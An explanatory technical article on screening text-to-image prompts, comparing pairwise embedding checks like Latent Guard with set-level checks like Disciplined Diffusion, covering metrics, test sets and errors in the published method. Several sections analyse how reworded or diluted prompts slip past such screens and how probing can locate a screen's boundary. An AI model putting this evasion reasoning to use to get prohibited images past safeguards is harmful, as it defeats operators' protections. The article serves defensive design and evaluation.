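# Screening image-generator prompts against sets of examples instead of single harmful concepts

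## What a prompt screen does and how it is measured

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney create a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Some people request sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited pictures, so many operators add a prompt screen, which is software that examines the prompt and decides whether to let the generator run. Some screens use pairwise checks, which measure how close the prompt is to each harmful concept on a list, one at a time, and flag it if it is too close to any of them. Others use set-level checks, which compare the prompt with whole groups of stored harmful and harmless examples and decide based on its position relative to both groups.

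### From prompt to picture

An image generator first passes the prompt to a text encoder, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion and many other generators use the text encoder of CLIP, a model from OpenAI. The encoder's base version has 63 million parameters, 12 layers and a limit of 76 tokens (words or fragments of words) per text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It produces one embedding per token, and the embedding at the final position serves as a summary of the whole text.

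Newer generators have largely stopped using CLIP. The five that Wang, Li and colleagues tested in *InGuard* (2026) take their embeddings from Qwen or InternVL models, which are large language models or closely related models that also handle images. Much of the published work on prompt screens still uses CLIP, so those results may not apply to current products.

Picture-making starts from random noise. In the design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced, the noise sits in a compressed space much smaller than the final image, and a network removes it step by step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, give a formula for one step, which in shortened notation reads

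$$z_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(z_t - b_t\,\epsilon(z_t, t, e)\bigr)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture with $t$ steps left, $e$ is the embedding of the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The constants $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed in advance; $b_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise the step removes, and $a_t$ rescales what remains. The text steers the result because its embedding is an input at every step. After the last step, a decoder expands $z_0$ into pixels.

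### Where a check can sit

The simplest check is a word list. The one in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) has a separate dictionary for each category, from 20 terms for bloody content to 440 for logos. It matches only spellings, so it misses unlisted synonyms and blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

A text classifier processes the prompt as ordinary language. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes one that uses DistilBERT, a small language model, and flags any prompt scoring above 0.5. A large language model can do the same job and handle context better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AEIOU* that the weakness of both is that they work separately from the generator, because a prompt that a general-purpose classifier rates as harmless can still lead a particular generator to produce a prohibited picture.

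An embedding check works on the encoder's output, which the generator uses to make the picture. The generator has to compute this output anyway, so the check adds little computation. *InGuard* tested small classifiers, of 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters, that read each generator's own embeddings. They wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for a separate text classifier of 282 million parameters, and graded sexual and gory content more accurately. However, the training and test prompts came from the same production process, so the result is weaker evidence of how the classifiers would handle unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

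Checks can also run while the generator makes the image. Many generators process each step twice, once with the prompt and once without. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the two outputs at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then stops the job or lets it continue. This difference shows how that generator responds to the prompt, which no text check can measure.

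Checking the finished image gives the best evidence, because clever wording cannot hide what the image shows, but by then the operator has already used the computation needed to generate it. The table gives rough timings, which come from different set-ups, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. The figures for checking text come from *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), the best-known pairwise check.

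| Check | What it reads | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Spelling of the prompt | Negligible |
| Large language model | Prompt as text | 0.383 seconds (Liu and colleagues) |
| Embedding check | Text encoder's output | 1 millisecond against 578 concepts (Liu and colleagues) |
| Check during generation | Generator's internal activity | 0.7 to 23 seconds before a flagged job stops (Li and colleagues) |
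| Check of the finished picture | Pixels | 2.4 to 62 seconds of drawing, plus the check itself (Li and colleagues) |

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare two embeddings, most screens use cosine similarity, which measures how far they point the same way. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

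The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first two entries describe scenery and the third describes violence. A harmless street scene is (4, 3, 0), the same street with a violent act is (4, 3, 2), and the concept "violence" is (0, 0, 1). The harmless scene has a similarity of 0 to the concept, and the violent one has a similarity of 2/5.39, or 0.37, so a threshold of 0.3 would separate them. Yet the two street scenes have a similarity of 0.93, because they share most of their content.

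If the violent prompt described the street at twice the length, its vector would become (8, 6, 2). The violence would be unchanged, but the similarity to the concept would drop to 0.20 and the prompt would pass. Real encoders don't separate topics so neatly into individual entries, but the dilution still occurs. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of off-the-shelf text encoders on this task to the influence of the other words in a prompt.

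### Why CLIP does not sort safe from unsafe

CLIP was trained for a different purpose, matching images with their captions. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for the roughly 1.07 billion wrong pairings in each batch. Training therefore positions a caption to help pick out the right image, regardless of whether that image should be published. Two photographs of the same beach, one with clothed bathers and one with naked bathers, both show sea, sand and people, so their captions will lie close together.

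Wang and colleagues plotted CLIP's summary embeddings for more than 35,000 harmless, openly harmful and disguised prompts, and found considerable overlap between the groups. Liu and colleagues saw the same mixture with another plotting method. Both methods reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separable in the full space. Liu and colleagues got stronger evidence by using CLIP's similarities as a screen. When they tested it on harmful prompts built around concepts from the list, a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

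The encoder does hold the relevant information. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts separate clearly in some of its attention heads (parallel units that each extract something different from the text). Their explanation is that the final summary blends these signals with everything else in the sentence. This is a reason to train an extra layer on top of CLIP, as Latent Guard and Disciplined Diffusion do, instead of using its raw similarities.

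Overlap also causes false alarms. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) reports that some harmless texts, such as celebrities' names, lie close to sexually explicit words in CLIP's space.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that a screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it classifies correctly.

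Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a screen that flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones has a detection rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 5% and an accuracy of just under 95%. A screen that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. But an accuracy of 80% on such a test can mean that the screen blocks every harmful prompt and 40% of harmless ones, or that it blocks no harmless prompts and misses 40% of harmful ones, and the difference matters a great deal to an operator.

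Most screens give each prompt a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a prompt gets flagged. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 70% above is a rounded AUC of 0.697.

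AUC and accuracy can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. On the Unsafe Diffusion collection, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.726 for raw CLIP similarity and 0.699 for a method based on the language model BERT, but the BERT method has the higher AUC, 0.749 to 0.641. They tuned the threshold separately on each outside collection. This inflates the accuracy figures, because an operator cannot tune a threshold on prompts it has not yet received.

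The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, against the detection rate, also called recall. The area under this curve is the AUPRC. In the example of 10,000 prompts, precision is 90 out of 585, or 15%, so most flagged prompts were harmless. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful prompts in the test set, which is 0.5 in a balanced set and 0.01 in the example, so AUPRC values are not comparable between sets with different shares of harmful prompts.

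Both areas summarise a range of thresholds, including many that no service would use. A more practical measure is the share of harmful prompts the screen catches at a fixed false positive rate. Li and colleagues set this rate at 5%. At that setting, an off-the-shelf text classifier caught 46% of the nudity prompts in one attack collection and 11% of those in I2P, another widely used set, while their own check during generation averaged between 92% and 96%, depending on the generator. They set the threshold for 5% using 300 harmless prompts, which allows only 15 false alarms, so the rate on new prompts of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

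Some researchers instead report the false positive rate at 95% detection. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this figure as crucial for commercial services, where frequent false alarms are unacceptable. Studies can also differ in what they count. *Patronus* (2025) tests a safeguard inside the generator, where the same text can yield different pictures, so it runs each harmless prompt from five random starting points and counts attempts rather than prompts. A text screen that gives one verdict per prompt doesn't need these repeated runs.

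### The test sets

A handful of prompt collections recur throughout this literature:

- CoPro, which Liu and colleagues built with a language model, has 226,104 harmful and harmless prompts around 723 harmful concepts.
- I2P has 4,703 human-written prompts in seven categories of inappropriate content, by the count of Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*; many experiments use only its 931 sexual prompts.
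- I2P++ adds harmless COCO captions to I2P, which has no harmless prompts of its own.
- Unsafe Diffusion supplies 932 human-written harmful prompts in five categories.
- COCO captions are people's plain descriptions of photographs, and serve as harmless text.
- NSFW-56k holds 56,000 sexually explicit prompts, which its makers derived from images.
- OVERT, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), contributes 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, along with 1,785 harmful ones.
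- The attack collections, among them Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and P4D, contain prompts that researchers wrote or optimised to get past filters.

In these sets, the label "harmful" applies to the prompt's text, and the image it produces may not be harmful. When *InGuard* ran the sexual prompts from I2P through five current generators without any guard, only 3% to 16% of the images were pornographic, compared with 45% to 60% for Ring-A-Bell. Some of the I2P prompts that a screen "misses" may therefore be safe to let through.

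The harmless prompts in a test set need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. I2P++ pairs prompts from an online art community with plain photo captions, so a screen might score well partly by recognising a style of writing. Some screens also block everyday photo captions, which should be easy to accept. Lee and colleagues found that Latent Guard blocked 13.5% of their COCO sample and GuardT2I, a screen that translates embeddings back into text, blocked 32.9%.

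Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing a prompt with sets of examples should do better on both counts. They reason that a disguised prompt may score just below the threshold for one concept but is unlikely to resemble harmless prompts as a group. Testing this argument requires measuring whether comparison with sets catches more harmful prompts than comparison with single concepts at the same false positive rate.

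## Checking a prompt against sets of harmful and harmless examples

Zhang and colleagues published Disciplined Diffusion in May 2026 as a safeguard for Stable Diffusion. A retrieval stage scores each prompt by comparing it with sets of stored harmful and harmless text examples. If the score indicates harm, an editing stage finds and blurs the offending regions of the picture. An operator could also use the retrieval stage alone to block prompts.

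### How the retrieval stage works

Some of the published definitions contradict one another, but the steps are consistent if the similarities, labels and threshold all use the same convention for which direction indicates harm.

CLIP's text encoder $f$ first turns the prompt $p$ into an embedding $h = f(p)$. The encoder is frozen, so training doesn't change its parameters and the generator can keep using its output. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which of CLIP's outputs they use, but the natural choice is the summary embedding at the final position. *SafeGuider* (2025) uses this embedding in a safeguard that runs a plain classifier on it and retrieves no examples.

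A small neural network $g$, the projection network, then maps $h$ to a new embedding of length 1:

$$z = \frac{g(h)}{\|g(h)\|}$$

With lengths of 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is simply their dot product. To counter the overlap in CLIP's own embeddings, training moves prompts with the same label together and prompts with different labels apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give a standard loss (the quantity that training reduces) for this purpose. For prompt $i$ in a training batch it is

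$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / T)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / T)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of other prompts in the batch with the same label as $i$, the lower sum runs over all other prompts in the batch, and the constant $T$ controls how strongly the closest prompts dominate. Suppose $T$ is 0.1 and a harmful prompt shares its batch with only two other prompts, one harmful and one harmless. If its similarity is 0.8 to the harmful one and 0.2 to the harmless one, the loss is about 0.002. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 6, and training will change $g$ to reduce it. When Khosla and colleagues moved the averaging inside the logarithm, accuracy on a standard image classification test fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

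The check compares a prompt with a reference library of labelled examples, which Zhang and colleagues call a memory queue. The operator passes each example through $f$ and $g$ once and stores the result with its label. Adding an example later takes one more pass and no retraining, although the benefit depends on which examples the operator chooses.

The check computes a new prompt's similarity to every entry in the library. It keeps the $K$ most similar harmful entries, $N_H(z)$, and the $K$ most similar harmless ones, $N_B(z)$. The default $K$ in Disciplined Diffusion is 11. The search is a single matrix multiplication, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the size of the library.

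The check then reduces each group to one number. Zhang and colleagues use a function that aggregates the cosine similarities in the group, and the plain mean is the simplest choice:

$$s_H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a \in N_H(z)} z \cdot a \qquad\qquad s_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b \in N_B(z)} z \cdot b$$

They call the two results distances. If one wants true distances, $1 - s_H$ and $1 - s_B$ will do.

Finally, a second small network $q$ takes these two numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1:

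$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-q(s_H, s_B))}$$

If the training labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, $r$ estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the check flags the prompt when $r$ reaches the threshold $t$. The projection network maps each prompt to a point in space, and the classifier $q$ determines which combinations of the two similarities count as harmful.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as comparing a prompt with "concept distributions". In Disciplined Diffusion, these are the 11 harmful and 11 harmless entries nearest to the prompt, so they are local samples that change from one prompt to the next. In statistics, the phrase would suggest a probability density, a function that gives the relative likelihood of every possible embedding, but Disciplined Diffusion does not fit one.

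Measuring an input's distance to stored examples has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about the shape of the data, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which uses this approach to detect unfamiliar inputs. The main alternative in that paper, Mahalanobis distance, summarises the data by its centre and spread, and the calculation can be numerically unstable.

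Harmful text also seems too varied for a single summary. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, took 30 terms from each of seven harmful categories and found the main directions along which each category varies in a text encoder's space. The harmful categories overlapped about as little as unrelated harmless ones, and much less than groups of dog breeds, which the paper used as an example of related categories. By a standard measure, the 210 terms together spread over about 187 directions out of a possible 210, which mainly shows that the terms had little in common. A check that compares a prompt only with nearby examples doesn't require the examples to have anything in common.

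### Four prompts compared

The following example uses invented similarities to compare a pairwise check with the set-level check. The pairwise check flags a prompt if its similarity to any harmful example is at least 0.55. The set-level check uses $K = 3$ and replaces the learned classifier with the difference of the two means, $s_H - s_B$. It flags the prompt if this margin is at least 0.10.

| Prompt | Nearest harmful | Nearest harmless | Highest harmful | Margin | Pairwise check | Set-level check |
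|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.30 | Flags | Flags |
| Reworded harmful | 0.53, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.22 | Misses | Flags |
| Innocent, with a loaded verb | 0.57, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.57 | −0.16 | Flags wrongly | Passes |
| Heavily reworded harmful | 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.01 | Misses | Misses |

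The reworded prompt scores just below the pairwise threshold, but it is still much closer to harmful examples than to harmless ones. The innocent prompt might be about a photographer shooting a wedding. It is close to one harmful entry about gunfire because of the word "shooting", but it is far from the other harmful entries and close to several wedding scenes. The heavily reworded prompt is almost exactly between the two groups, so neither check helps classify it.

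No pairwise threshold classifies both prompts correctly, because the innocent prompt scores 0.57 and the reworded harmful prompt scores only 0.53. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompt would also flag the innocent one. The margin correctly ranks the harmful prompt as more dangerous than the innocent one.

The set-level check differs from the pairwise one by averaging over several neighbours and subtracting the similarity to harmless examples. In this example, either change alone leads to the same four decisions. Using only the nearest neighbour on each side gives margins of 0.32, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01. Averaging the harmful similarities and ignoring the harmless ones gives 0.58, 0.51, 0.35 and 0.43, with a threshold of 0.50. The two changes would have to be tested separately to find out which matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed other components in their tests, but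 not the harmless half of the library.

Averaging can also miss harmful prompts. Suppose a prompt closely matches one harmful example of a rare kind, with harmful similarities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.22 and harmless ones of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. The pairwise check flags it easily, but the set-level margin is only 0.06, so the prompt passes. The innocent prompt that averaging correctly let through also had one close harmful neighbour and two distant ones, and the average treats both cases alike. A value of $K$ is safe only if the library holds about $K$ examples of each kind of harm.

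Zhang and colleagues give a real example of the innocent type, a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair. Its nearest harmful entry is sexually explicit, which they attribute to the verb, but scoring the prompt over 11 neighbours leaves it unflagged. They argue that matching on the single nearest entry would have misclassified it. The example shows that the mechanism can work on a real prompt, but they chose the prompt themselves. They also don't report its similarities to harmless entries, so it is unclear whether the averaging or the harmless examples kept the prompt from being flagged.

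Park and colleagues independently developed a similar margin, but without the averaging. Their system, CALM, pairs each stored harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart. For every pair, it subtracts the prompt's similarity to the harmless phrase from its similarity to the harmful one. It then takes a smooth maximum over the pairs in each category and acts on the prompt if the result is above zero. A single harmful phrase can therefore trigger action, as in a pairwise check, but only if the prompt is more similar to it than to its harmless counterpart. CALM uses the score to decide which parts of an embedding to correct, rather than to block the prompt.

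Pairwise checks can also use harmless examples. Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard on harmful prompts and harmless versions of the same sentences, for instance with a murder replaced by a kiss. Training on these pairs made the network more sensitive to the part of a sentence that makes it harmful. When Latent Guard classifies a prompt, however, it uses only the distances to harmful concepts, so if an ordinary scene lies near one of them, its similarity to harmless examples cannot offset that.

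### Is a whole set harder to imitate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their method is robust because "adversarial prompts cannot easily imitate an entire benign distribution". Earlier work in image recognition also checked inputs against many stored examples. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposed comparing a network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on training examples, so that the system would treat a prediction as reliable only if similar training examples supported it.

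"Entire" overstates what the check requires, though, because a prompt needs to be close to only $K$ harmless entries and may be very far from all the others. Adding harmless entries to the library can never lower $s_B$, since the check always keeps the closest ones. A larger harmless collection therefore reduces false alarms but also gives a disguised harmful prompt more chances to be close to harmless entries.

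The toy embeddings from the explanation of cosine similarity, with two entries for scenery and one for violence, show how this can happen. Suppose the library contains one harmful example, (4, 3, 3), and one harmless example, (4, 3, 0). The violent prompt (4, 3, 2) has a similarity of 0.99 to the harmful example and 0.93 to the harmless one, so it is correctly placed closer to the harmful example, by a margin of 0.06. With twice as much scenery, the prompt becomes (8, 6, 2). Its similarity to the harmful example falls to 0.94, while its similarity to the harmless one rises to 0.98, so it is now closer to the harmless example. Dilution with scenery, which weakens a simple pairwise check, can therefore also defeat a comparison with harmless examples.

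A trained projection may reduce this problem, but Latent Guard addresses it more directly. For each concept on its list, it weights the prompt's words by their relevance to that concept and builds a separate embedding of the prompt. Words about scenery then count for less when the concept is violence. Disciplined Diffusion uses the same embedding of the prompt for every comparison. A well-designed pairwise check can therefore handle long prompts better than a set-level check.

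The claim that several similarities are harder to change than one also depends on how independent they are. Write $m_H$ for the average of the $K$ harmful neighbours' embeddings and $m_B$ for the average of the harmless ones. The mean of several dot products is the dot product with the mean, so

$$s_H - s_B = z \cdot m_H - z \cdot m_B = z \cdot (m_H - m_B)$$

As long as the nearest entries stay the same, the check measures the prompt's position along a single direction. A reworded prompt can pass if its embedding moves far enough along that direction, even if it doesn't resemble every harmless neighbour. The direction changes when other entries become the nearest, so across the whole space the boundary can bend around clusters of examples, which a single direction wouldn't allow. Close to any particular prompt, however, the boundary is almost as simple as a pairwise threshold.

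The distance the embedding has to move depends on the length of $m_H$. If $\rho$ is the average similarity between pairs of harmful neighbours, then

$$\|m_H\|^2 = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,\rho}{K}$$

Suppose a rewording has to lower the mean similarity to 11 neighbours by a small amount. If the neighbours are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the embedding has to move at least 3.3 times as far as it would to lower its similarity to one neighbour by the same amount, ignoring the requirement that its length stay at 1. If $\rho$ is 0.8, it has to move only 1.1 times as far, because moving away from one neighbour also moves it away from nearly all the others.

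Neighbours of the same prompt must be somewhat correlated, since they are all close to the same point. The mean similarity $s_H$ can't be greater than the length of $m_H$, so 11 neighbours with a mean similarity of 0.9 to the prompt must have an average similarity of at least 0.79 to each other. At a mean of 0.58, the minimum is 0.27. Training the projection network adds to the correlation by pulling all harmful prompts together.

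If this training reached its minimum loss, it would remove the advantage of using sets. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the loss reaches its minimum only when all examples with the same label land on a single point. The proof assumes equal numbers of examples per label and a network flexible enough to place each example anywhere. With two labels, the two points are exactly opposite each other. If a new prompt has a similarity of $c$ to the harmful point, it has a similarity of $c$ to all its harmful neighbours and $-c$ to all its harmless ones. The margin is therefore $2c$ for any value of $K$. This makes the set-level check a pairwise check against one learned concept, where a margin threshold of 0.10 is equivalent to a similarity threshold of 0.05.

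Real training stops short of the loss's minimum, although Graf and colleagues found that image networks can come close. Khosla and colleagues discard the projection network after training and classify from the layer before it. Zhang and colleagues instead search for neighbours in the projection's output, which is the space that the loss compresses. Their network doesn't seem to have collapsed, because they report similarities from about 0.2 to 0.6 among the 11 nearest entries for one explicit prompt. Anyone building such a check can compute the similarities among harmful entries after training. If nearly all of them are close to 1, retrieving 11 neighbours gives the classifier little more information than retrieving one.

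Theory gives another reason for caution about small $K$. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied classifiers that take a majority vote among the $k$ nearest examples. They proved that, where the two classes overlap, a classifier with fixed $k$ loses all robustness as the number of stored examples grows, because the nearest point with a different label gets ever closer to any given point. Accuracy can still stay high. Their guarantee of robustness requires $k$ to grow roughly as $\sqrt{d\,n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding. For 10,000 examples and 128 entries, that is about 3,400 neighbours, ignoring constants. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high for practical use.

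The theorem doesn't directly apply to Disciplined Diffusion, which averages similarities within each class instead of counting votes. It also allows any tiny change to the input, while a person writing a prompt can choose only among actual words. Still, it undermines the general idea that checking a few neighbours makes a classifier robust.

The check reduces everything it computes to one score and compares that with one threshold, so someone who can submit many prompts and see which ones pass still has only one boundary to find. Zhang and colleagues try to hide which prompts pass by returning an edited picture instead of a refusal. This may well make probing harder, but an operator could do the same with a pairwise check.

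Set-level checks do have a more modest advantage over pairwise ones. Some rewordings, such as those with an unusual style or odd spelling, lower a prompt's similarity to everything. They can bring a prompt below a pairwise threshold while leaving the difference between its harmful and harmless similarities about the same. To pass a set-level check, the rewording has to make the prompt less similar to harmful examples relative to harmless ones. This makes evasion harder, but much less so than if the rewording had to imitate harmless prompts as a whole.

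Retrieval's advantage over a plain classifier is less clear. *SafeGuider* and *InGuard* train classifiers directly on text embeddings, which can also learn from harmless examples and draw a curved boundary. Both networks in Disciplined Diffusion's retrieval stage learn from the same sort of labels as these classifiers. The clearest practical advantage of retrieval is that the operator can add examples without retraining. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it is also more accurate than a plain classifier.

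### What no comparison can recover

Every step after the encoder uses only the embedding $h$, so two prompts with the same embedding get the same projection, neighbours and score, even if only one is harmful. No reference library can separate them, and neither can a pairwise check on the same embedding. In practice the embeddings will rarely be identical, but the closer they are, the harder it is for any later step to tell the prompts apart.

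CLIP is weak on some distinctions that matter for screening. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a test in which models of CLIP's type did only slightly better than chance at matching pictures to pairs of captions that use the same words in different orders. It also cites a theoretical result that one shared embedding space can faithfully represent at most one of these: basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations, and negation. If a prompt is harmful only because of who does what to whom, its closest neighbours may well be harmless scenes with the same people and objects.

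Sometimes an embedding contains the relevant information but cosine similarity doesn't reflect it. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked photographs by their similarity to phrases such as "no umbrella". CLIP placed a photograph without the object above one with it only 11% of the time, and versions with extra training on negation or word order did so at most 19% of the time. The embedding did change when the word "no" appeared. When they isolated the part of the embedding that the object's name couldn't explain, that part pointed the right way for 68% of comparisons but was too weak to affect the ranking.

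These experiments compared text with pictures, while a prompt screen compares text with text, so the figures may not transfer. The distinction between raw similarities and a trained projection still applies. If the encoder represents negation only weakly, adding up 11 raw similarities instead of using one will not make the negation easier to detect, because each similarity has the same weakness. A trained projection might amplify the weak signal if its training prompts include negations.

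Wording also affects which neighbours the check retrieves. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 search queries against roughly a million still images from videos, then repeated them with small changes. When the changes were synonyms or paraphrases, the old and new top results overlapped little. The overlap increased when they compared longer lists of results. If the same holds for a library of texts, a larger $K$ will make the retrieved set change less when a prompt is reworded, but it will also bring in entries with little connection to the prompt.

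Even when the encoder represents the relevant meaning well, some harmless prompts will always be close to harmful examples in its embedding space. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful terms from ordinary harmless ones. It detected 94.5% of unseen harmful terms and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27% of harmless terms on neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies. Part of this 27% is probably due to the training data, which contained no harmless terms of this kind. A set-level check could store some of these terms in its library.

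### Contradictions in the published method

Anyone implementing Disciplined Diffusion from the paper will run into four contradictions.

| Element | Published version | Consistent version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rule, given for comparison | The inequality is the wrong way round, so prompts close to a harmful concept pass | Flag the prompt if any similarity is at least the threshold |
| Loss for the projection network | Mixes similarities with distances | Use similarities throughout, as Khosla and colleagues do |
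| Neighbours during training | The text takes them from the library, the algorithm from the current batch | Use the batch to train the projection network and the library to train the classifier |
| Score and threshold | The equation flags low scores, while the text and the threshold tests fit a rule that flags high ones | Label harmful prompts 1 and flag high scores |

Cosine similarity and cosine distance are easy to confuse because one rises as the other falls. Liu and colleagues state their rule in cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. A prompt passes only if its distance to every concept is at least the threshold. If the rule is restated in similarities, the inequality reverses, so a distance of at least 0.45 becomes a similarity of at most 0.55. The same confusion can do more damage in a training loss, where a wrong sign would push prompts with the same label apart.

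The contradiction about the score is the most dangerous, because the code will run without an error. In the published equation, a high score means harmless and the check flags prompts below the threshold, so raising the threshold could only increase the number of flags. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that a lower threshold flags more prompts, and in their tests the share of I2P prompts flagged fell from 98% to 91% as the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They also say the prompt about licking hair passes because it scores below the threshold.

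The default threshold is 0.05. Under the equation, the check would flag a prompt only if the estimated probability that it is harmless were below 5%, so a developer who copies both the equation and the default could let most harmful prompts through. The rule that fits the text is much stricter, because it would flag any prompt with an estimated probability of harm of at least 5%. A developer who keeps the published labels, with 1 for harmless, can get the strict behaviour by flagging scores of 0.95 or lower.

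The order of training needs some care as well. A consistent procedure has four steps:

1. Train the projection network on batches of labelled prompts with the loss from Khosla and colleagues, then freeze it.
2. Compute all the library entries with the final network. Entries from an earlier version of the network are not comparable with new prompts.
3. For each training prompt, retrieve neighbours from the library, compute $s_H$ and $s_B$, and train the classifier on these two numbers. If the prompt is itself in the library, leave its own entry out. Otherwise it will find itself with a similarity of 1, and the classifier will learn to expect closer matches than new prompts can provide.
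4. Choose the threshold $t$ on prompts that played no part in the other three steps, including near-duplicates of library entries.

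## Choosing what the reference examples represent

Disciplined Diffusion stores individual examples of harmful and harmless prompts, which works if new prompts resemble the stored ones. A builder can instead model only the harmless prompts and flag whatever looks unlike them, which works if harmful prompts look unusual. A third option is to replace the individual examples with a summary of each concept, but this works only if the concept is simple enough to summarize.

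### Storing both harmful and harmless examples

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a screen from Meta that combines a library of labelled prompts with a language model. They built the library from CoPro's training set, which has 61,128 prompts grouped by concept. For each concept, they used k-means to sort the harmless prompts into seven clusters and the harmful prompts into another seven. K-means starts with seven centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They kept only the most central prompts, 3,484 harmless and 3,566 harmful, which together make up about 12% of the training set.

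Clustering keeps a library small without losing much variety, because it reduces a hundred near-copies of one prompt to a single entry. But a fixed number of clusters per concept gives a narrow concept as many entries as a broad one. The most central prompt in a cluster is also a typical one, while the hard decisions usually concern prompts near the border between harmful and harmless.

The screen handles a new prompt in four steps:

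1. A text encoder designed for search, DRAGON RoBERTa, computes the prompt's embedding.
2. The screen retrieves the two nearest harmless examples and the two nearest harmful ones.
3. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for this task, reads the prompt together with the four examples, their labels and a short explanation of each label.
4. The probability that the model assigns to the answer "unsafe" is the score.

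The language model processes the prompt's words, so it can give different verdicts on two prompts with the same embedding, which Disciplined Diffusion's retrieval stage cannot do. A poor embedding can still cause the wrong examples to be retrieved. Running a model of this size also takes far more compute than comparing embeddings.

Class-RAG reached an AUPRC of 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts, but so did the same language model fine-tuned without retrieval. The examples could therefore improve results only on harder material, such as prompts with altered spelling. Chen and colleagues also tested Class-RAG on I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, first with the CoPro library alone and then with examples from those two collections added.

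| Examples added to the CoPro library | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

About 16% of the prompts in I2P++ are harmful, so random guessing would score about 0.16, and the original library did little better. The first 212 added examples produced more than half of the total gain on I2P++. The score was still rising at 1,691, so the experiment doesn't show how large a library needs to be.

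One table misprints Class-RAG's average on I2P++ with the full library as 0.912. This average covers ordinary prompts and eight kinds of altered spelling. The text gives it as 0.677, and the table's nine rows do average about 0.68.

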